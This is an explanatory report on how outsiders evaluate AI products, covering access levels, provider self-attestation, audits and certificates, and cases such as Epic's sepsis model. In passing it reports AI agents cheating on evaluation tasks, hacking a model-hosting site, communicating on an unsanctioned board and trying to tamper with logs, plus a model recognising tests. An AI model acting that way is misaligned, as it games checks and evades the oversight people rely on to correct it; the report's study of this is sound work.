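# Transparency and its limits in evaluating AI products: trade secrets, liability, and the range from self-attestation to full disclosure

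## The evidence an evaluator of an AI product can get

An evaluator of an AI product judges, from outside the company that develops or sells it (the provider), whether the product does what the provider claims and what harm it could do in use. The evaluator can be any outsider, such as a hospital, employer, insurer, regulator, researcher or journalist. The product may be a general model, such as OpenAI's large language model GPT-6 Astra, or a narrower tool that reads X-rays or ranks job applicants, often built on another company's general model.

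Evaluators of AI products have different decisions to make. A hospital decides whether to sign a contract. An insurer sets a premium, though *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are new and poorly understood. A regulator decides whether a product may go on sale, and a publisher of ratings decides how companies rank against one another.

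The provider knows more about the product than outside evaluators do. It chose the training data, ran the tests and saw the results that it did not publish. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024) gives the example of an employer buying a hiring tool, who might need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. Often they don't. If the provider trained the tool on people who already hold the job, earlier hiring decisions had filtered that group, so it differs from the applicants. The employer cannot see this in the tool's scores, and the provider has never seen this employer's applicants, so neither can compare the two groups alone.

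*Information Flow* is a chapter of a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, which asked for public comment in April 2023 and received more than 1,440 replies. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) describes the agency's response as a chain in which information about a system feeds independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds consequences such as regulation, lawsuits and lost sales. On this view, disclosure has little value by itself. The commenters disagreed about independent evaluation. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) records that a trade-union institute called self-certification insufficient, while others feared "audit-washing", the use of weak audit criteria to make a system look sound. NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk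 systems where they have the authority. The Trump administration has since taken a different direction, according to a later update to *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* (Werner, 2024), so the report is still a guide to how Americans framed the problem but no longer to federal policy.

### The ladder of evidence

Information, the first link in that chain, varies widely in strength, from the provider's unsupported word to full public disclosure.

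The least an evaluator can get is self-attestation, a provider's own statement that nobody else has checked. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set itself the year before. Gear Live (2026), a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the target, defined it, measured it and judged the result. Most of the supporting figures concerned spending and volume. By mid-August, for example, the median OpenAI researcher using coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them. Heavy use is consistent with a capable system, but it doesn't establish that the work was good.

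Published documentation gives the evaluator more evidence. Providers commonly issue a model card, a structured description of a model with its intended uses and test results, or a system card, which covers the whole product around the model. OpenAI (2026) used the change log of its system card for GPT-6 Astra to correct its scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. Someone reading only the original card could hardly have caught the mistake.

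A provider may also show documents in confidence, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that bars the recipient from passing the information on. Such contracts exist largely to protect trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because others lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It loses that status if it is published, but can keep it if it is disclosed in confidence. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, used confidential material for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of a risk report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence, so that readers who cannot check the evidence can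 see which conclusions rely on it.

The next level of evidence is an audit or certificate from someone else. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of whether a company's claims are true or whether it meets a standard. Assurance is the confidence that such work gives to people who did not do it themselves. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that people use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. One common audit, SOC 2, examines how a company protects its customers' data. A hospital can learn something from a SOC 2 report about how a vendor handles records, but not whether the vendor's software misreads X-rays. Brundage and colleagues observe that some leading AI developers obtain SOC 2 reports, but that outside checks on AI-specific dangers, such as theft of a model or attacks that exploit the way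 it learned, are far less developed. They propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels for stating how much confidence an audit supports.

With black-box access, the evaluator can use the product, but only by sending inputs and seeing outputs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a test of this kind, in which the model attempted interactive puzzles that ARC Prize designed. It scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. In a second configuration, ARC Prize's software carried the model's reasoning from one request to the next in a form ARC Prize could not read. Black-box access is enough for some questions. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) suggests that input and output data may suffice for a researcher who wants to know whether an application has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes.

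Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities or the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the raw reasoning text and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR's main measurement is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated so often on METR's software tasks that the result was about 11 hours if cheats counted as failures and more than 270 if they counted as successes. METR published both figures and called none of its estimates robust. It also said that this kind of testing could not settle whether training was teaching models to hide misconduct from the provider's monitoring.

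White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its architecture, and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while working). In a recent example, staff at Anthropic, the provider of Claude Mythos Preview, found signs that the model took its situation for a test at a rate of 6.5% in its activations and 0.8% in its written output. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites this result in arguing that outside evaluators should get the same access as a provider's own testers.

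An evaluator needs training data, internal records and access to staff to learn why a company released a model, what data went into it, and who knew about a fault. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a post of the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that they tried to tamper with logs. The investigators saw far more than a user could, but OpenAI defined which week counted as the incident.

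A provider that discloses everything releases the model's weights, code and data to the public. BLOOMZ, a language model from the BigScience research project, came close to this. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) notes that the project released the model with a card detailing the specific sources of its training data and a paper on its training method.

The levels of access are only partly cumulative. White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access, but an evaluator can have all of a model's weights without knowing anything about its training data or how its release was approved. A vendor of hospital or hiring software may itself have only black-box access to the general model inside its product. Brundage and colleagues therefore conclude that an audit of such a vendor is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

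### How much, to whom, and who vouches

People who call for transparency, or claim to offer it, usually conflate three independent questions: how much the provider shows, to whom, and who vouches for what it shows.

An evaluator of Meta's Llama 2 could examine every weight and still not know whose text the model was trained on. Anyone could download the weights, but NTIA found that Meta described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. For the first LLaMA model, Meta had given a breakdown, including 67% from one collection of web pages and 4.5% from the code site GitHub.

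Bank supervisors have long seen a great deal of information that the banks' customers never see. One commenter cited by NTIA held up as a model the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places its own team inside each major bank in the city. AI has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tooling and details of their safeguards so that it could look for weaknesses.

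Who vouches for an evaluation is the easiest question to overlook. METR had fairly similar access in two exercises but different freedom to publish its conclusions. OpenAI reviewed METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol on the informal understanding that it was checking for confidential material, and METR says the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust oversight. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared internal models and their raw reasoning text. None of the four had a right to approve the public report, though each could redact its own non-public information or drop out silently before approving any of that information for publication.

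| Case | How much | To whom | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "research intern" | A definition and usage figures | Everyone | OpenAI alone |
| Llama 2 | All weights, little about the data | Everyone | Anyone who tests the weights; Meta alone for the data |
| GPT-6 Astra puzzle test | Inputs and outputs | The tester, which published the score | ARC Prize |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Reasoning text, a "railfree" version, answers to questions | The tester, under a non-disclosure agreement | METR, subject to OpenAI's approval |
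| Safeguard testing in Britain | Non-public tooling and safeguard details | A government body | UK AISI |

Third-party assessments differ in what the assessor examines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer ran its own tests from those that apply independent methods. Only the second kind produces new measurements by a method the developer did not choose.

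### What secrecy costs and what it protects

Brundage and colleagues argue that an evaluator with only public material can rarely establish the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. If a model card leaves something out, the evaluator cannot tell whether the provider is hiding it or never found out. Some faults also don't show in a model's behaviour. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists suppressed capabilities and hazardous knowledge that a developer only partly removed as examples of what black-box testing cannot reliably detect.

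Providers still have real reasons to refuse access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that even output probabilities, a modest form of grey-box access, can let an evaluator infer details of a model's size and architecture. Evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally pass know-how between them. A version of the model that never refuses a request is useful for testing, but would be just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count at least two leading AI companies that have had research secrets stolen. The data may also belong to other people, as when an evaluator needs loan applicants' records to test for bias in lending.

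Liability, meaning legal responsibility for harm or for a broken obligation, also discourages transparency, because a plaintiff may later use a provider's record of a fault as evidence. Researchers also face legal risk, since a company can accuse them of breaching its terms of service if they probe a product without permission.

Most of these reasons weigh heavily against public disclosure but much less against disclosure to a few people bound by contract. Charnock and colleagues think providers can likely manage the remaining risk with technical controls, contracts and on-site reading rooms, though they base this on practice in other industries and do not measure it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also urges that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. However, confidential disclosure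 requires the public to trust the people who were given access.

### Access at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. Providers seldom opened a model for testing more than a few weeks before launch, and rarely if ever shared training data, model internals or even basic documents about training. The deepest access known to the paper's contributors consisted of testing through an interface, some private documents, reasoning text, versions of the model that do not refuse requests, private assurances from the company, and one staff interview. Evaluators also faced practical obstacles, including tight limits on the number of queries and models that changed during a test. Some providers switched to a weaker version under heavy load without telling anyone.

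Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators also had little time, typically days rather than weeks, and that two of the best-connected, Apollo Research and the UK institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI gave testers somewhat more time. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a published rating of AI companies, put OpenAI's longest continuous access for an outside tester at two to three weeks.

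The four-company exercise and the six days at OpenAI, both in 2026, went further than anything on that list. But the companies gave this access voluntarily, and a provider can stop giving it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing a Financial Times story, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic left the UK institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, while giving similar American organisations access to the same model.

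## Judging the provider's own statements

Deeper access depends on the provider's consent, so most evaluators begin with what the provider has written about its own product, and many never get anything else. Some of these statements deserve a good deal of trust and others almost none, and an evaluator can often tell which without any access.

### Forms of self-attestation

The provider decides which questions a model card or system card addresses and how to answer them. Such documents can be long and still omit basic facts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave six of 13 developers, including OpenAI and Google, no credit for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, though many of them publish a card or a technical report.

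In a vendor questionnaire, a buyer such as a hospital or bank writes questions about security, privacy and testing, and the vendor's staff answer them. The wording matters a lot, because a vendor can truthfully answer yes to "Do you test for bias?" after one test of an old version. A request to attach the most recent bias test, with its date and the number of people in it, is harder to satisfy with so little effort.

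A declaration of conformity is a signed statement that a product meets a law or a technical standard. Manufacturers in the European Union issue them for toys and machinery, and the EU's AI Act also requires them from providers of high-risk AI systems. For many products the manufacturer checks its own compliance, so its declaration is self-attestation, unlike a certificate from an outside body.

In a signed security attestation, a company officer affirms that the company follows named security practices. American defence contractors, for instance, score themselves against a government list of requirements and file the result. The signature makes a particular person answerable for the statement.

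Marketing figures are the shortest of a vendor's statements and probably the most widely read. A vendor's website may give an accuracy rate with no definition, date or sample size. The same figure deserves more trust if the vendor repeats it in the contract, since the buyer then has a remedy if it is wrong. If the vendor refuses to put an advertised figure in the contract, the buyer has reason to question it.

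### Five questions to ask of a statement

If a vendor advertises hiring software as "fair and 95% accurate", the evaluator should first ask whether the claim is specific enough to be false. If only 5% of applicants suit the job, a program that rejects everybody is 95% accurate. "Fair" might mean that the software passes men and women at the same rate, or that it makes mistakes about them equally often, and software can do either without doing the other. To make the claim specific, the vendor would have to state the product version, the people or cases in the test, and what it measured.

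Readers need to know the method behind a provider's figure as well as the figure itself. Wan and colleagues quote a model card in which Meta put the emissions from the same training at 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent by one accounting method and at zero by another. The larger figure reflects the power grids that supplied the electricity, while the zero credits Meta for buying renewable energy. A reader who saw only one figure could not have inferred the other.

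One way to judge a provider's claim is to ask whether an outsider could check it, and with what. Anyone with black-box access can repeat a test if the provider publishes the questions and the code. Outsiders cannot check other claims at all. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that querying a model cannot show whether the people in its training data consented, or whether the developer paid its data workers what it reported.

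A statement also deserves more trust when the provider has more to lose by making a false one, which depends on the penalty and the chance that somebody finds out.

Omissions are the hardest thing to judge in a provider's statement, because nothing in the text marks them. Comparing the statement with competitors' statements and the provider's own earlier ones helps reveal them. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it left them out of its 2025 report. Someone who read only the 2025 report might think the company had never measured them.

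### An advertised error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. Such software sometimes hallucinates, meaning it produces incorrect or misleading text. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same threshold. To interpret these rates, a hospital would need to know how a critical hallucination differs from a severe one, and whether the rates are per summary, per sentence or per patient.

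Even without definitions, an evaluator can work out how much checking such a figure would take. If testers examine a random sample of *n* outputs and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a rate of 1 per 100,000, they would need about 300,000 outputs with no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of reading. A vendor might have done this, or had software do some of it, but then it has a large study that the hospital can ask to see.

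Texas investigated Pieces and announced a settlement in September 2024. The Texas Attorney General's press release (2024) describes the advertised metrics as "likely inaccurate", but doesn't include the state's own estimate of the error rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no penalty, and complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement. So the case doesn't establish how often the software erred.

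The settlement's terms are more useful to an evaluator than the accusation. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them. Pieces must also disclose harms it knows of or could reasonably know of, and the requirements run through 2029 (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). A hospital could have asked for nearly all of this before signing with Pieces.

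Hospitals also tend to ask one another about vendors. About a week before the settlement became public, Pieces announced a $25 million funding round in which two health systems were prominent investors. A hospital that asks for a reference should find out whether the hospital giving it owns part of the vendor.

### A sepsis model in the vendor's tests and outside them

A performance figure can mislead a buyer even when there is a method behind it. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic's fact sheet listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that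 the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 paper by University of Michigan researchers, reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood research institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts for 18% of patients, and only about 12% of its alerts were correct.

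In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, drawn from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team used criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. A warning that arrives after treatment has begun can count as a correct prediction in a test, but it doesn't help the patient. A hospital that had asked how Epic defined sepsis and when it counted a prediction could have foreseen at least part of the gap between Epic's claimed accuracy and the Michigan team's results.

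A buyer also can't reliably predict how the model will perform at its own hospital from one other health system's result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. An Epic spokesperson says in Becker's Hospital Review's *epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition did not exist when the company built its first model. The new version also learns from local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so Epic has no single accuracy figure to advertise. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports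 a 2026 test on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is much better, but the researchers still found a low share of correct alerts, a heavy alert burden and large differences between institutions. They advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients, which hospitals often fail to do with such tools.

### What providers publish and what they withhold

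Cases such as Epic and Pieces came to light because someone examined one number closely. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more, but in less depth. It measures what developers of general models disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on how the company built the model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use. For the third edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from public sources. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest the results. This edition covers the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, and newer models have since replaced them.

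The average score was 41 out of 100. The top group, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, with IBM scoring 95. All three sell mainly to businesses. Seven better-known developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and much of the fall in 2025 comes from changes in the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the team made many of the others stricter. A developer used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now it must list the capabilities it deliberately trained for. Four companies were also new to the index and scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. The drop in participation is better evidence of a decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025)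 records that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

Companies withhold most about the data that went into the model and about what happens once people use it.

| Topic | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data (size, languages, subjects) | 15% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
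| Impact (who uses the model, and in which products) | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Protections for those who build on the model or use it | 75% |

Companies also disclose capabilities more readily than risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues note that capability scores help to sell a model, whereas a published risk may invite lawsuits. Outsiders could check few of the published tests. Two companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for risks. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may score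 well from memory, so a benchmark score in a model card gives an evaluator reason to run a test and should not replace one.

The index rewards developers for disclosing information but does not establish that the information is true. It also gives credit for some explained gaps. For example, a developer that lacks a figure because its cloud supplier holds it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier.

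### What an evaluator can infer from silence

An evaluator should check that a provider really hasn't disclosed something before drawing conclusions from its silence. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found extra material on 13 indicators per company and missed material that the researchers had found on 8. After seeing their draft scores, the companies corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of about 19 of the 100 indicators and gained nearly 10 points. So a fair amount of apparent secrecy is just poorly organized information, and asking the provider directly can clear it up.

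If the provider has been asked and still says nothing, economic theory suggests that buyers should assume the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, now called the unraveling argument, in 1981. Suppose that a product's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, that the provider knows the number and can prove it at no cost, and that buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If every provider kept quiet, buyers would expect 50, so any provider above 50 would gain by disclosing. Once those providers had disclosed, the silent products would average 25, so any provider above 25 would gain by disclosing. This would repeat until only the worst provider had no reason to disclose, so buyers should treat silence as a quality of zero.

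Real providers stay silent far more often than this argument predicts. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that it fails when disclosure is costly, for example because competitors learn from it. Suppose disclosure costs 20, so a provider of quality *q* ends up with *q* − 20 if it discloses. If all providers below a cutoff *t* stay silent, their products average *t*/2, and buyers will pay that much for a product whose provider is silent. A provider at the cutoff does equally well either way, so *t* − 20 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 40. Providers above 40 disclose, and those below 40, whose products average 20, stay silent.

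If the provider of a product of quality 35 stays silent, buyers value the product at 20. Disclosure would leave the provider with only 15, so it rationally stays silent even though the product is better than buyers think. Half of the silent products are better than buyers think, so an evaluator would be wrong to treat all of them as worthless.

In this example, the average quality of silent products equals the cost of disclosure for costs up to 50. At 50, nobody discloses and silence carries no information. An evaluator should therefore ask what disclosure would cost this provider, using other companies' behaviour as a guide. IBM met all 34 indicators on how it built its model, so openness about such things can't be ruinous for everyone, although a company fighting copyright suits has more to lose. Wan and colleagues also noticed that Anthropic and Google disclosed how they protect their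 models against theft, even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other facts.

The evaluator can also lower the cost of disclosure by offering to keep the information confidential. If that reduces the cost from 20 to 5, only providers with products below 10 stay silent, and those products average 5. Refusing to share information even in confidence is therefore a much stronger sign of a poor product than refusing to publish it.

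Some providers are silent because they never ran the test. Suppose half of all providers never ran it, the rest know their quality, and disclosure is again free. Buyers can't tell an untested product from one whose provider is hiding a bad result. By the same reasoning as before, the cutoff is about 41, and only about 29% of the silent providers are hiding anything. For a hospital, though, an untested product may be as unwelcome as a bad one. The useful question to ask the vendor is "Have you measured this?", because a false answer is a lie, while an omission usually isn't.

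The argument also assumes that buyers notice when a provider discloses nothing. If they take a silent product to be average, at 50, providers below 50 have no reason to disclose even when it costs nothing. The silent products then average 25, so buyers pay twice what they are worth. Finally, the argument depends on disclosures being true. If a provider could state any number with little risk, a claim of 90 would be no better evidence than silence.

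### Three fallacies of data disclosure

Lawmakers have tried to end some of this silence by requiring disclosure. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, makes developers of generative AI post a summary of their training data, and the EU's AI Act has a similar rule. Also in January 2026, Shen and colleagues argued that such policies rest on three fallacies.

A disclosure law has a specification gap when the facts it requires can't serve its stated purpose. A person who wants to know whether a model's developer used their photographs needs a way to ask whether a particular item is in the dataset. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent a hospital's patients needs a large random sample, or all of it. A summary provides neither. Even full access might not show whether the model is biased. Representative data don't guarantee an unbiased model, and they aren't required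 for one, because a developer can correct for skewed data during training. In California, the gap widened as the bill advanced and legislators, under pressure from industry, reduced "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and exact counts to ranges.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what anyone checks. Campaigners often ask for "nutrition labels" for AI, so Shen and colleagues examined how well food labels have worked. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Statements about training data are harder to verify than vitamin content. A model may have been trained on a text that no tester can get it to reproduce, and it can also produce passages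 it was never trained on by combining fragments. AB 2013 assigns no agency to check developers' statements. Full disclosure may also expose a developer to copyright suits that cost more than the fine for disclosing too little.

The impact gap is the possibility that even accurate disclosures change nothing. American home buyers face some 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do not stop predatory lending. Someone buying an AI product who does understand a disclosure still needs an alternative, and there is none if every good model learned from the same scraped web pages. Providers may also respond to disclosure rules in the wrong way. After the United States required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more product labels listed it, because over-reporting is less risky for a company than leaving it out.

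Google similarly warns in its AB 2013 statement that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". This is true of almost any large collection of text, so the warning could hardly turn out to be false. OpenAI posted a short, equally general document. Anthropic gave the most detail of the three, but Shen and colleagues judged none of the statements specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright. They analyzed legal texts and other industries just as the law took effect, so their paper can't show how developers will behave after a few years under it.

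Defenders of disclosure can reply that even an imperfect statement gives others something to hold the provider to, and the cases above support them. Texas could investigate Pieces because the company had published a number, and the Michigan researchers could compare their results with Epic's fact sheet. Voluntary promises can work in a similar way. Of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. After the index's team asked about these protections, some companies made new disclosures, and 8 of the 13 in the index now describe what they do.

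The reply holds only for statements specific enough to be wrong. If Pieces had advertised its software only as "highly accurate", Texas would have had much less to investigate. If regulators and journalists pursue only the companies that publish figures, other companies will learn to publish none. Buyers are better placed to correct this, since they can prefer vendors that define their figures and ignore figures that come without a definition. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) likewise places the burden on developers to prove that their systems perform as claimed, and suggests independent certification as one way to do so.

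## Judging an audit or certificate made by someone else

An independent certificate makes a buyer depend less on the provider's word and more on the auditor's work, which varies just as widely. "Independently audited" can mean that the auditor spent three days reading policy documents or several months testing the product. The logo on the provider's website looks the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs the audit report, or at least a description of what the auditor did.

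### What to find out about an audit

An auditor may have examined a company's management process, a model, or the product that customers use. A hospital buying software that drafts discharge letters mainly cares about the product. An audit of the vendor's procedures can show that somebody is responsible for investigating errors, and tests of the underlying model can show how it handles medical questions. But neither covers the vendor's instructions to the model, the records the software retrieves, or the filters on its output, all of which also affect the letters.

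A company can easily pass an audit against its own policy if the policy demands little. An evaluator should look for a criterion that the product could have failed, such as a maximum error rate, and find out who set it.

An auditor's access limits what the auditor can conclude, since someone who has only read a company's rules can't know whether staff follow them. The date of the testing and the version of the product tested matter more than the date on the certificate, which may be months later.

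The evaluator should also ask who chose and paid the auditor, and who could change the text of the report. A company has good reasons to correct factual errors and remove secrets before publication. If it can also reject conclusions, the public sees only the audits the company liked. Outsiders can seldom tell which of these rights a company had. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers of general models nearly always negotiate the terms of an evaluation in private.

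### ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. An outside certification body checks the system and issues a certificate, usually for three years with a shorter check each year. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process for assessing how its AI affects people, but it is little evidence of how a product behaves. The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on bias, so two certified vendors could sell products of very different quality. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A buyer should therefore read the scope and ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the standard's controls and justifies any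 the company left out. The risk assessment for the particular product would be even more useful.

SOC 2 reports follow criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor may add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity". In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the vendor's controls were suitably designed as of a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, which makes it much stronger evidence. The accountant judges processing integrity against the vendor's own commitments and would not normally check whether, for example, a summary of a patient's record is right. A report may also leave out subcontractors, including the company whose general model receives the customer's text. Vendors usually share the full report under a non-disclosure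 agreement. A buyer learns far more from the accountant's tests and any failures listed in a Type 2 report than from the fact that the report exists.

AIUC-1 comes closest to examining the product itself. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that also arranges insurance for AI, published it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. It calls for a review of policies and for outside testers to attack the agent, for example by trying to make it leak data or invent facts. It also calls for them to repeat the tests at least every quarter. The certificate lasts a year. It is evidence that the agent withstood the testers' attacks in the configuration they used. It doesn't establish how often the agent errs on one hospital's patients, and the tests can miss rare failures.

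### The four AI Assurance Levels

A buyer who sees one of these certificates still doesn't know what the auditor could have missed. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels for developers of the most advanced general models, to try to make that explicit.

| | Level 1 (limited) | Level 2 (moderate) | Level 3 (high) | Level 4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
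| Access | Several versions of one system, with output probabilities and reasoning text; a few internal documents; key staff | Grey-box access to the main systems, without safeguards if needed; safety records; some training data; staff across departments | White-box access to all models; all training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | As level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and several independent teams |
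| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring equipment or hardware; collusion among several parties | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
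| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Achievable; pilots done | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor takes on trust. A level 1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements. A level 2 auditor relies mostly on evidence gathered directly, but still assumes that the areas sampled are typical and that the company isn't deceiving anyone. Level 3 requires trusting only that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Level 4 draws on the verification of arms-control treaties and allows for a rich opponent who cheats whenever possible.

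An assurance level expresses how sure the auditor is of a conclusion, not how good the product is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The wording of the conclusion should also fit the level. In the paper's example for level 1, the auditor tested a system through an interface for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A vendor that describes this result as "independently verified as safe" is claiming more than the auditor found.

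Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures very uncertain, but a single hospital is unlikely to commission a $300,000 audit for one purchase. The levels suit general models with millions of users, though a buyer of narrower software can still ask what the auditor accepted without checking.

### A level 1 audit, and the search for a level 2

Level 1 is roughly what AI companies already get from the outside testers they commission, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage and colleagues cite METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as an example. Three of their paper's 48 authors work at METR, so the classification is not independent of METR.

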